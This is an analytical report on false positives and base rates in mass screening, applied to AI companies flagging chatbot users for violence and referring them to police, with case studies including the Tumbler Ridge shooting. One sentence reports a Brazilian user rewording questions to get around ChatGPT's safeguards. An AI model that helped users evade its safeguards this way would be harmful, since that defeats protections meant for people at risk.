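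Companies therefore need to report precision separately for each kind of misuse. Suppose a company with 1.2 billion users ran that spam screen alongside the violence screen and combined the results. About 10.8 million flags would be correct and 2.4 million wrong, a precision of 82%, but nearly all the correct flags would be for spam. A person flagged for planning violence would still have less than a 1% chance of actually planning it, and a judge or police officer who relied on the 82% figure would badly overestimate the evidence against that person.

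### A closer look at those flagged

Taipale (2007) answered Jonas and Harper in a statement to the US Senate, *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*. He did not dispute the arithmetic, and calculated that a 99.9% accurate search for 3,000 terrorists among 300 million people would find 2,997 of them and flag about 300,000 other people. But he objected that critics imagined a single search with serious consequences for everyone flagged. Real systems, he argued, use several stages, and each flag should lead only to further screening.

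This is a good reply if the company really treats a flag only as a reason to investigate. The classifier in the chatbot example cuts the number of people to examine from 1.2 billion to 1.2 million and misses only a tenth of the dangerous ones. The National Research Council also thought that agencies, if they used the polygraph at all, should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate.

But the next stage has to be much better at telling dangerous users from harmless ones. The council pointed out that when doctors use an imperfect screening test for a rare disease, they usually have a more accurate test for the people it flags. Polygraph examiners had no such test and needed a detailed investigation instead. AI companies have a similar problem, because most of the users still flagged may be harmless even after reviewers have read the whole log.

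Reviewing flagged users also affects their privacy. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) warned that false positives in counterterrorism programmes could invade the privacy of ordinary people, whose records make up most of the data. In the chatbot example, reviewers would read private conversations from nearly 1.2 million harmless users. At five minutes per user, this would take the team of 20 in the earlier example more than two years.

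Besides reading the highest-scoring cases first, companies can look for links between accounts. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, criticised simple base-rate arguments for treating every person as a separate case. They simulated 5,000 people in groups of five and made 2% of the groups hostile. Each person had an imperfect risk score and links to other people, about half of them within the same group. Averaging each person's score with those of their contacts separated hostile from harmless people better at every threshold.

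The method could help with scam centres and influence campaigns, which use many connected accounts. But Jensen and colleagues acknowledged that it would provide almost no advantage against someone who acts alone, as many mass shooters do. It could also fail if members of a harmless group all got high scores for the same reason. If five friends were writing a crime series together, for example, the software might count each friend's high score as evidence against the others. The simulation's base rate of 2% was also 2,000 times the rate assumed for violence in the chatbot example.

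### Repeated signals

A second flag can be very strong evidence. In the chatbot example, if the two flags' errors were independent, their combined likelihood ratio would be 900 × 900, or 810,000, and the probability that a user with both flags was planning violence would be 89%.

When the same person is flagged twice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A novelist whose third chapter triggers the classifier will probably trigger it again with the fourth. Suppose half of the harmless users who get one flag get another, compared with 90% of the dangerous ones. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.8 and raises precision from 0.9% to 1.6%.

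Companies that use intrusion detection systems face a similar choice. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the signals makes the system useless. It proposes policies based on waiting times instead. A company can gather more evidence while it waits, but an attacker also has more time.

Looking for more kinds of warning sign can cause a company to flag more harmless users, depending on how it combines the signs. Suppose there are 20 signs, each of which appears in 5% of harmless users, independently of the others. A company that flags only people who show all 20 will flag almost no harmless users, but one that flags anyone who shows at least five will flag about 0.26% of them, or 3.1 million people out of 1.2 billion. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives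 a more extreme example, in which a rule of this kind raises the chance of a false match from about 1 in 10³⁵ to 1 in 10,000 per person. More signs do help if they are much more common in dangerous users than in harmless ones and the company weighs them by their likelihood ratios rather than just counting them.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

The number of wrong flags depends on whether a false positive rate of 0.1% applies to messages, conversations or users. In the chatbot example, it applied to users. If the classifier instead wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and each of the 1.2 billion users has 100 conversations a year, there would be about 120 million wrong flags a year among 120 billion conversations.

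If the 12,000 people planning violence each reveal it in two conversations, 24,000 of the 120 billion conversations are dangerous, or 1 in 5 million. The classifier would correctly flag 21,600 of them, but about 0.02% of all the conversations it flagged would be dangerous.

The number of people affected depends on whether the wrong flags fall on the same users. If every harmless conversation had the same independent chance of a flag, about 114 million harmless users (9.5%) would get at least one in a year. If the wrong flags were concentrated among crime writers and others who often discuss violence, and each person wrongly flagged got 20 on average, 6 million people would be affected.

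Critics of mass screening can overestimate how many people it would wrongly flag. In 2003, the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, warned that a monthly search of all Americans' records with a 0.1% error rate could wrongly identify as many as 3 million people a year. Jensen and colleagues objected that the association had assumed the mistakes would mostly involve new people each month, when the software would probably keep flagging many of the same people. The true number could be as low as a tenth of that estimate.

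A company that closes accounts after a single flag should therefore measure what share of harmless accounts get at least one flag over a set period. If each user has 100 conversations a year and errors are independent, the classifier can wrongly flag only about 1 in 100,000 conversations to keep that share at 0.1% a year.

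## What have other mass screening programmes learned from following up their flags?

The chatbot example uses assumed numbers because nobody has followed up a large sample of AI companies' flags. People have done this for some older kinds of screening. Police check companies' reports of child sexual abuse material, banks sometimes learn the outcome of their suspicious transaction reports, and researchers have tracked patients and offenders rated dangerous by a screening tool.

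### Police checks of child abuse reports

US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they find on their services. The reports go to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which forwards them to police around the world.

Germany's federal police office, the BKA, received 205,728 of these reports in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them, or 52%, to be criminally relevant under German law, according to *Sexueller Missbrauch von Kindern* (Bundesministerium des Innern, 2025), a press release from the German interior ministry. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA still gets more than 500 reports a day and that about half are still not criminally relevant.

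Meister and a member of parliament he quotes call the other half false reports, but some of them may be correct by the standard the company used. Suppose a 16-year-old sends a nude photo to her boyfriend of the same age. A US company that finds the photo has to report it, while German law exempts some pictures that teenagers make by consent for their own use. The company would be right about the image, and the BKA would be right that there was no crime. (The two teenagers would still have had strangers looking at their photo.)

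A relevant report also doesn't necessarily lead to a conviction. BKA staff look for a starting point for an investigation, and according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, they forwarded cases to state authorities about 16,000 times in 2024. One case may combine several reports, so this doesn't mean that police dropped the other 90,000. The BKA's president said that 75% of leads result in a suspect being identified. The ministry's count doesn't cover what happened after reports were found relevant. In September 2026, Rupp, Jünger and colleagues (2026) asked the government in a set of parliamentary questions, *Effiziente Strafverfolgung im digitalen Raum*, how many of the 106,353 reports had led to investigations, searches, charges or convictions.

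Irish police gave a more detailed breakdown of the 4,192 reports they received in 2020. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained the breakdown and published it in *An Garda Síochána unlawfully retains files on innocent people* (2022).

| How Irish police marked the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IP address could not be progressed further | 940 | 22% |
| Child abuse material | 852 | 20% |
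| Below the threshold | 606 | 14% |
| Age undetermined | 506 | 12% |
| Not child abuse material | 471 | 11% |
| Actionable | 409 | 10% |
| Viral | 333 | 8% |
| Self-generated | 75 | 2% |

The police did not define most of these terms. They also marked 51 reports as adult content. The eight groups in the table add up to exactly 4,192, which suggests that each report got one main label and that the 51 are already counted in one of those groups. If so, the 409 actionable reports are separate from the 852 marked as child abuse material.

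These figures allow very different estimates of precision. Counting only the actionable reports as correct gives 10%. Adding those marked as child abuse material gives 30%. Counting every report as correct unless the police marked it as something else gives 89%. The estimates differ so much because, in the largest group of reports, the police couldn't trace the IP address to a user, but the image may have been exactly what the company thought it was.

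Some of the people reported were clearly innocent. ICCL says the 471 reports included pictures of children playing on a beach. The police completed 265 files from the 409 actionable reports, but the unit that handled them kept no record of prosecutions or convictions.

The Swiss federal police, fedpol, examine each NCMEC report and forward it to the police of the canton concerned if the suspicion is substantiated, according to fedpol's *Paedophile crime* (2025), which gives no totals. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament who campaigned against the scanning of private messages, has said that fedpol estimated about 80% of the reports were not criminally relevant. The remaining 20% would be well below the German share, but without the underlying counts it is hard to know whether the two police forces mean the same thing by "relevant".

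The source of the reports also affects precision. Kinderschutz Schweiz, which runs a Swiss hotline for reporting illegal web pages, received 4,472 reports in 2024 and 2,432 in 2025. The 2024 total was higher mainly because of a temporary wave of automated reports, whose content fedpol found was not criminally relevant. Analysts at a similar Irish hotline classified 83% of the 61,317 reports they handled in 2025 as illegal, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Paywalls hit Hotline.ie’s ability to act on CSAM* (2026). More than three quarters of those reports came from international networks, where someone had probably already checked many of them. The analysts judge only the content, but the police also need to find a suspect.

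Police assessments can be wrong too. *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist* (Meister, 2026) describes how the BKA accused a hosting company of distributing child pornography because of two legal YouTube videos. The BKA had evidently not checked the videos, and it admitted the mistake only after a journalist asked.

### Known images, new images and text

Many child abuse reports start with hash matching against known illegal files. Someone has already judged those files, so the software only has to detect the same picture or a slightly altered copy.

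Matching images against a database of known illegal ones can keep false matches extremely rare. Hany Farid, who helped develop the matching tool PhotoDNA, told the US Congress in 2019 that its expected error rate was about 1 in 50 billion. If a company scanned a billion images and 1 in 100,000 was a known illegal one, the tool would find up to 10,000 of them and probably make no false matches. A classifier that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless images would make about a million such errors. But the database may contain a picture that someone misjudged or that is legal in the user's country, so even a correct match may not be an illegal image.

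Screening new images requires a classifier, which has to estimate a person's age and tell abuse from a family photo or a medical picture. In *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022), Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a father in San Francisco who photographed his son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and concluded he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

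AI companies use both methods. According to Anthropic (2026), the company sent NCMEC the following reports between January and June 2026:

| Source of the report | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | 12,614 | 84% |
| Classifier for new images | 2,018 | 13% |
| Grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a child and similar | 193 | 1% |
| Total published | 15,079 | |

(The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the published total.) Over the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports covering 126,226 pieces of content, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about eight times as many as Anthropic sent. OpenAI has a very large number of users, and the totals also depend on what users can upload and how hard each company looks, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT attracts more abusers per user. OpenAI doesn't separate hash matches from classifier finds, so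 we can't tell from its total how many reports depended on a new judgement.

For conversation logs, Anthropic's breakdown of its reports is more useful than either total, because most of the reports concern images that someone has already judged. The closest equivalent in a chat is an exact match to an item from an earlier investigation, such as a scammer's email address. A question about guards' shifts at a concert hall has no earlier finding to match. Even the smallest category, which includes grooming, covers conduct that is often visible in the messages, whereas a planned attack happens outside the chat.

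Even a correct match doesn't establish intent. EDRi (2023), a network of digital rights groups, cites a Meta analysis which found that 90% of the material the company detected in October and November 2020 was visually similar to earlier material. Facebook, as Meta was then called, also examined 150 accounts that it had reported to NCMEC, and estimated in *Preventing Child Exploitation on Our Apps* (2021) that more than 75% of these people had not meant to harm a child. Some had shared the image out of outrage, others as a tasteless joke. The sample is small and Facebook made the judgements itself. Still, a screen could flag only illegal images, and most of its flags would be wrong if the company treated them as evidence that someone meant to harm a child.

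Germany's 52% should not be used to estimate what share of AI companies' referrals about violence are correct. OpenAI's investigators select a few hundred cases a quarter, while NCMEC forwards hundreds of reports a day to Germany alone. This selection could mean that the violence referrals are correct more often. But a report about an image is usually easier to judge than one about a plan.

### Banks' suspicious activity reports

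Banks also have to judge strangers' intentions. In the United States, a bank generally must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect a crime or can find no lawful purpose for the transaction. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which makes it available to police and prosecutors.

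The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts from their software and filed about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that tracked follow-up from law enforcement, the median bank received it on 4% of its reports. If that rate applied to all 640,000 reports, law enforcement would have followed up on about 25,600, or one for every 625 alerts. This estimate is rough because the median bank's rate may differ from the rate for all reports combined.

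The rate appears somewhat higher in Europe. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) that investigators looked further into about 10% of suspicious transaction reports, a share that had barely changed since 2006.

Neither figure measures precision. A bank learns of the follow-up when an investigator contacts it, for example to ask for account records. If a detective reads the report in FinCEN's database without calling the bank, the bank has no record of it. For *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that 72% of them had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act to investigate crimes between 2015 and 2018. These included suspicious activity reports and routine reports of large cash payments. The 72%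 is a share of staff, so it doesn't measure what proportion of reports were useful, but it does show that police use the database much more widely than the banks' 4% would suggest.

A report can also be accurate and never be used. Police may not have time to read it, or the sum may be too small for a prosecutor to pursue. Another report may go unused for years until the same name turns up in a drugs case. Nobody checks a random sample of the unused reports to find out how many described real crimes, so precision can't be properly estimated.

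Banks get little feedback on the reports they file. GAO found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) that FinCEN and some law enforcement agencies had figures on how useful the reports were, but that FinCEN did not share them consistently. Agencies had advised a small number of individual banks on how to improve their reports, but not regularly. Many in the industry wanted more feedback.

Congress then required more feedback in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, and told the Justice Department to publish yearly statistics on how agencies used the reports. GAO found in 2022 that the department's first report lacked statistics the law required. Requiring agencies to give feedback evidently doesn't work if they never recorded which reports contributed to which cases. AI companies that want to hear from the police about their referrals could run into the same problem.

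Without good feedback on its reports, a bank mainly learns that failing to report is risky. Regulators can fine it for failing to file a report, while the law protects it from customers' lawsuits over reports that turn out to be wrong. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that high fines for missing reports can lead banks to file so many that the reports become less useful.

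Suppose banks file 10,000 reports, 5,000 of which concern real crimes, and the police have time to read them all. After a scandal, the nervous banks file 100,000 reports, 6,000 of which concern real crimes, but the police can still read only 10,000. If they choose at random, they find about 600 real crimes instead of 5,000, even though the banks have reported more of them. The police would miss fewer if they could rank the reports well. An AI company could over-report in the same way if the public blamed it for every attacker it failed to refer but rarely heard about the harmless people it did refer.

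Banks have several advantages over AI companies. They must verify who their customers are, while many chatbot accounts are tied to little more than an email address. Investigators can also follow a payment to the next account and find out whether the invoice behind it was real. Much financial crime consists of transactions that banks record, whereas a chat log usually ends before any crime begins.

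The reports also serve different purposes. A suspicious activity report can still be useful years later, when detectives find it in a database search. When OpenAI refers someone because of an imminent risk of violence, the police have to decide what to do that day, and a referral that only becomes useful four years later has not served its main purpose. US banks are also not allowed to tell customers about suspicious activity reports, so an innocent customer can't explain the payment that prompted one. By contrast, a user whose account an AI company has closed knows about it and can appeal.

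### Predicting suicide and violence

Researchers in medicine and criminal justice have come much closer to measuring precision. They take a group of people already rated by a questionnaire, a clinician or an algorithm, wait months or years, and then check death registers, hospital records or police files. They can also follow up the people rated as low risk, so they can calculate how many cases the ratings missed.

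Systematic reviews, which collect all the studies on a question, give the following results.

| What the tool predicted | Share of flagged people who did it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 5.5% | Carter, Milner and colleagues (2017), *Predicting Suicidal Behaviours Using Clinical Instruments* |
| Self-harm | 26% | The same |
| Suicide, by machine learning | 6% | Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), *Machine Learning Algorithms and Their Predictive Accuracy for Suicide and Self-Harm* |
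| Violent offence | 41% | Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), *Use of Risk Assessment Instruments to Predict Violence and Antisocial Behaviour* |
| Sexual offence | 23% | The same |

Precision can be even lower when a tool screens a wider population. Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths*, reviewed 64 models from 17 studies. Most were good at ranking people by risk, with AUCs of 0.80 or more. Yet for most of the models that predicted death by suicide, no more than 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide. Suicide is rare even among patients, so this is the same problem the National Research Council described in using polygraphs to find spies.

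Spittal and colleagues found that the algorithms also missed more than half of the people who later died by suicide or went to hospital for self-harm, rating them as low risk. These newer methods had not solved the problem, even though they drew on millions of medical records.

Tools for predicting violence look much better, but mainly because violence was common among the people they were used on. Fazel and colleagues combined 73 samples, many of them made up of prisoners or psychiatric patients, who were followed for about four years on average. Of the people the tools rated as moderate or high risk, 41% became violent. The tools gave that rating to 92% of those who became violent, but also to 64% of those who did not, a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 (0.92 ÷ 0.64). If 1 in 100,000 chatbot users was planning violence, a flag this weak would raise the chance to only about 1.4 in 100,000.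 Neither the 41% nor the 1.4 can be carried over to a company's users. The 41% depends on how common violence was in the samples, and the 1.4 comes from tools that rely on things like age and criminal record, while a company has the person's own words.

The tools were better at identifying people who were unlikely to be violent. Of those rated low risk, 91% did not commit a violent offence during the follow-up. But this figure also depends on the base rate, and even a useless tool would exceed 91% where violence is very rare.

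How long researchers follow people also affects precision. If a flagged man attacks someone three years after his assessment, the flag counts as a false positive in a two-year study but as correct in a four-year one. Doctors sometimes accept a long follow-up period because a patient may need care for years. For an AI company deciding whether to call the police tonight, an assault four years later would be weak support for the decision and might have nothing to do with the chat.

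Official records miss much violence. *Violence by People Discharged from Acute Psychiatric Inpatient Facilities* (Steadman, Mulvey and colleagues, 1998) followed patients for a year after they left hospital. Police and hospital records showed that 4.5% of them were violent. When the researchers also interviewed the patients and someone who knew each of them well, the figure rose to 27.5%. An AI company that counted only arrests could record many correct flags as mistakes. Interviews would help, but a company can hardly ask a user's relatives whether he has been violent. It may not know his real name, so it could also have trouble finding him in police records. Suicide studies have fewer gaps, because countries with good death registers record nearly every death, though officials sometimes misclassify the cause.

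Treatment can also make a correct flag look wrong. If a hospital keeps a patient in because a doctor flagged him as suicidal, and he recovers, researchers count the flag as wrong even though it may have saved his life. The reviews' precision figures could therefore be too low, and nobody knows by how much. AI companies face the same uncertainty whenever a ban or an arrest follows a flag.

A 1966 US Supreme Court ruling unintentionally removed some of this uncertainty. The Court held that New York had wrongly kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a high-security hospital after his prison sentence ended. The state then moved 967 patients in his position to ordinary psychiatric hospitals, although psychiatrists had considered them too dangerous to be there. Steadman and Cocozza followed these patients for *Careers of the Criminally Insane* (1974). Over about four years, roughly 20% assaulted someone, and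 the state found only about 3% dangerous enough to send back to high security.

The patients were mostly middle-aged by then and many remained in hospital, so they had fewer chances to hurt anyone than people living freely. Even so, the psychiatrists had evidently overestimated the danger. They could have gone on doing so for years, because nothing could prove them wrong while the patients stayed locked up.

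## What do shootings and police referrals show about judging threats from chats?

There is no public follow-up of chatbot users like the one of the New York patients. The public knows of only a handful of cases, which made the news because someone committed an attack after a company had flagged their chats, or because police acted on a company's report. OpenAI promised to revise its rules because of one such case, a school shooting in Canada.

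### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user from Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence. OpenAI's automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister.

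About a dozen employees discussed the account, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to call the Canadian police. The Next Web (2026) reports that they saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others". The managers applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold" and decided not to call. OpenAI closed the account and told nobody outside the company.

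The user then got around the ban with a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting returning banned users did not detect. According to police, the same person, by then 18, carried out a shooting on 10 February 2026 that killed eight people and wounded at least 25. The Standard reported that the dead included her mother and half-brother, whom police found at a house in the town. She apparently shot herself at the school. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and Canada's federal police confirmed that the company first contacted them after the attack, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*.

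### What the reviewers could know in June 2025

The news reports describe the messages only in general terms, so outsiders can't compare them with what a crime writer might type. But people who read the same log disagreed about what it meant.

They also had only part of the evidence. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter’s chats* (2026) lists several signs from outside ChatGPT. On Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, she had apparently built a game that simulated a mass shooting in a mall. She had posted about guns on Reddit. Local police had been to the family home after she started a fire while on drugs. The article doesn't date these signs, and some may have come after June 2025.

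If each of the four signs, including the chats, were ten times as common among future attackers as among other people, the one sign OpenAI had would have a likelihood ratio of 10. All four together would have a ratio of 10,000 if they were independent. The true figure would be much lower, because a person fascinated by guns may well post about them, build games around them and ask a chatbot about them without ever hurting anyone. Four signs are still better evidence than one, but no single organisation seems to have had all four before the attack.

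The best argument for referring someone on the basis of an inconclusive log is that the company doesn't have to be sure what the user intends if the police can find out more. Here, the police might have connected the chats with the fire, or discovered that the user had access to guns. But nobody knows whether a call in June would have prevented the shooting in February, because the police might have visited and found nothing they could act on.

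The managers' decision is defensible by the test they used, which was whether violence was imminent. The attack came seven or eight months later, which is not imminent in the usual sense of the word. But the test was a poor guide to whether this person would eventually kill someone, which is what people wanted to know afterwards.

### A looser test for referrals

OpenAI has worded the old test in several ways. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that a referral required a "credible and imminent risk" of serious physical harm to others. The Standard quotes the company as requiring a "credible or imminent plan". O'Leary wrote that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". These differences could change which cases are referred. Someone can be a risk without having a plan, and a credible plan for next year isn't imminent, so it would meet only the "or" version.

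The newer criteria still require an imminent and credible risk, but they no longer require the user to have discussed a target, a means and a time. O’Leary told the minister that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if the company discovered it today.

That may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the new test is better, because anyone can write a test that catches a case they already know about. A rule to refer everyone who describes gun violence for several days would have caught this user too, but it would also have referred many novelists. To judge the change, outsiders would need to know how many other accounts from June 2025 the new test would have sent to the police, and the letter does not include that number.

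In her letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary said that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so the work had started before the attack. She did not mention applying the revised criteria to accounts that the company had already banned. Such a check might have turned up the shooter's account in time to call the police.

Canadian ministers were plainly dissatisfied when they met OpenAI on 24 February. By O'Leary's account, they stressed that no community should have to face such a tragedy. The company promised a direct line to the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April. These responses don't show whether the decision was reasonable given what the staff had read in June 2025. Politicians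 and executives were responding to eight deaths, and people who know that a disaster happened tend to judge earlier decisions more harshly, as the experiment about the flooded city showed.

Courts will face the same problem. Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) describes mounting legal battles over whether AI companies do too much or too little to prevent violence. In April, Florida opened a criminal investigation into whether ChatGPT played a part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. OpenAI denies this and argues that ChatGPT gave only information that was already public. The Florida investigation concerns the help a user received, which a reader can check in the log, whereas the criticism over Tumbler Ridge is that staff failed to predict what a user would do.

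OpenAI says it limits police alerts to cases of imminent risk because broader alerts could cause unintended harm, according to The Standard. In April, it wrote that most bans for violence still don't lead to a police referral, even under its newer criteria. The June 2025 ban, which OpenAI did not report to the police, would therefore still be a typical case.

### The farmer in Espírito Santo

In the Brazilian case, OpenAI did refer the user to the authorities. The fullest account is a BBC report, published in Spanish by Teletica as *Peligrosa consulta hecha a Chatgpt provocó que la Policía lo detuviera* (2026). Over almost two months, the 36-year-old farmer wrote that he liked seeing other people suffer, that he was thinking of buying a gun and shooting at the police so that they would kill him, and that he had offered a man 50,000 to kill him and his son. He wrote that the man had refused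 because the son was a child. Investigators say the farmer also looked into poisons, including ricin, and reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

This was far more specific than anything publicly known about the Tumbler Ridge chats. The state police received the report through the FBI and Brazil's Ministry of Justice and arrested the man three days later, on 19 June 2026. They hurried because they believed he meant to kill his son before the 20th, so they could not wait to see whether he would.

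Officers found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope with a knot in it. Brenno Andrade, who heads the state's cybercrime police, said the search had corroborated everything the company had provided. But his investigators were still waiting for tests on what they had seized, and were examining the man's phone to see whether he had contacted a hitman. The police thought the rope might point to suicide. A search could confirm much of what the farmer had written about his life without showing that he was going to kill the boy.

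He left custody after 54 days because the investigation had fallen behind. Neither his detention nor his release shows whether the accusation is true. When the BBC published its report in September, prosecutors had brought no charges and the investigation was continuing. He wears an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. He denies that he meant to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot, as everyone does.

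The lawyer's complaint that investigators received only half of the conversation is undisputed. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a longer version of the BBC report, quotes Andrade as saying, "We did not receive the answers he was given." Maíra Fernandes, a criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the whole exchange was needed to see whether ChatGPT had merely responded to the man or had steered the conversation. OpenAI had both halves and did not explain to the BBC why it had sent only the man's messages.

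Other accounts were less cautious about what he would have done. Correio Braziliense (2026) reported a week after the arrest that he had recorded the details of the crime in ChatGPT. In August, *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, credited the arrest with the "prevention of potential harm". The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. A researcher who counted entries like this one would record the flag as correct, although the police were still trying to find out whether it was.

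### Threats typed to Claude

News outlets have reported at least three cases since August 2026 in which Anthropic contacted the authorities about a Claude user.

In the first case, a man told Claude on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned his account. He later told the San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. By 4 September, police had neither arrested nor charged him, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026).

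An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's safeguards had worked as intended. Yet nearly four days passed between the message and the call, which would have been too late if the man had meant to act sooner. The message may have waited over the weekend for a reviewer, or reviewers may have read it at once and doubted it. Brinsa objects that Anthropic's published policies don't explain who makes such decisions, how quickly, or by what threshold, and without this information outsiders can't tell whether the delay was due to slowness or care.

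The second case involves a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. At 5:10 a.m. on 26 September she told Claude that she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office right now. Twenty hours later she wrote that this was the last chance and she had got a new gun that day. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) cites an arrest report saying that Anthropic's software flagged the messages, reviewers read them, and the company alerted the police. Deputies arrested her at home, as *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. The sheriff said she told investigators she used Claude like a diary. Tech Times UK noted on 5 October that Anthropic had not confirmed the case, so this account depends heavily on the police.

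When the woman sent the second message, she had not done what she had said she would do "right now", which makes it somewhat more likely that she was venting. But she now claimed to have a new gun. Anthropic couldn't check whether she did, but the police could, and the company would probably have gained little by waiting for a third message.

In the third case, a man in South Korea threatened Anthropic's headquarters. The company gave his messages and user data to the FBI, and South Korean police visited him and found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*, published on 3 December. The police finding is useful because it is evidence from outside the chat. It makes an attack less likely, but he may have meant the threat and not yet obtained the means to carry it out.

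### More than 200 referrals in three months

These cases are a tiny part of the total, since OpenAI alone made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. The company says referrals are disrupting violent plots, and it linked to two news reports as support, one about the Brazilian farmer and one about a stalking case in Florida. OpenAI chose these examples itself, and the farmer's case is not among the 200, because police arrested him in June.

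As Rijo points out, OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved. It gave no figure for arrests or charges, and did not separate threats against particular people from broader plots. It also gave no count of cases in which police investigated a user and found no danger, so the published figure would be the same whether officers had cleared 150 of the 200 people or only five. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report for early 2027, but has not committed to including these numbers.

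Without the number of users screened, we can't tell from the published count what share of the people planning violence OpenAI is finding. The earlier invented example had a chatbot with 1.2 billion users, 12,000 of whom were planning serious violence. In that case, 200 referrals would reach at most 1.7% of them, but the same 200 could reach two thirds if only 300 people were planning violence.

OpenAI loosened its criteria for police referrals after June 2025. Figures for earlier quarters would give a rough idea of how many more people it refers under the new criteria, but referrals could also rise if ChatGPT gained users, if the software got better at finding threats, or if staff became more nervous after Tumbler Ridge.

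### Reading a log backwards from an attack

An attacker's chats are easy to recognize as alarming after the attack, but how well such chats predict attacks depends on what proportion of the people who write them become attackers. This is different from the proportion of attackers who wrote alarming chats. The Tumbler Ridge case involves one attacker and gives no information about how many other users had similar logs.

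The next table assumes that exactly one person from the group goes on to attack.

| Users with equally alarming logs | Chance that any one of them is the attacker | Others referred along with the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 999 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 99,999 |

In the first row, few people would object to calling the police about all ten, but in the last row few would propose it. The attacker's log is the same in every row, so rereading it more carefully can't show which row is closest to the truth.

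OpenAI's count allows a rough estimate of how many logs the company finds at least as alarming as those from the Tumbler Ridge account. If it really would refer that account today, and applies the same test to everyone, there are probably hundreds each quarter. At 200 a quarter, there would be 800 a year. If one of those 800 people would otherwise have committed a mass shooting, about 0.1% of referrals would be correct as predictions of a mass shooting, although some of the other people might have committed lesser violence. This estimate relies on OpenAI's statement that it would now refer the account, which it made after it knew about the attack, and leaves out similar logs that the software never flagged.

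A Massachusetts case shows how knowing about a killing changes the way people read a log. In August 2026, prosecutors charged a teenager with murdering his mother and younger brother. They said he had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about killing his family, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT to create* (2026). If the charge is true, the stories look like preparation. Before the killings, a reviewer might have seen a teenager writing horror, and that reading would presumably be right for most teenagers who ask for such stories.

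The news also leaves out attackers whose chats were unremarkable. If a man asks ChatGPT only for recipes and then stabs someone, few journalists will write about his chatbot use. The known cases therefore make it look as though attackers usually reveal themselves in their chats, but nobody has published the share who do. Even perfect reviewers could catch no more than that share of attackers by screening chats.

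### What an arrest leaves open

Cases that end in an arrest have a different problem, as the Brazilian case showed. If the police arrest someone before an attack, no one can observe whether that person would have carried it out.

| | No referral | Referral, and police step in |
|---|---|---|
| User would have attacked | Attack | Usually no attack |
| User would not have attacked | No attack | No attack |

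Only the top left result clearly reveals a mistake. When police step in and no attack follows, the company can count the case as a disrupted plot whether or not there was one. So the public learns about missed attackers, while mistaken referrals can pass for successes. A company that learned only from missed attackers would keep lowering its threshold for referring users to the police.

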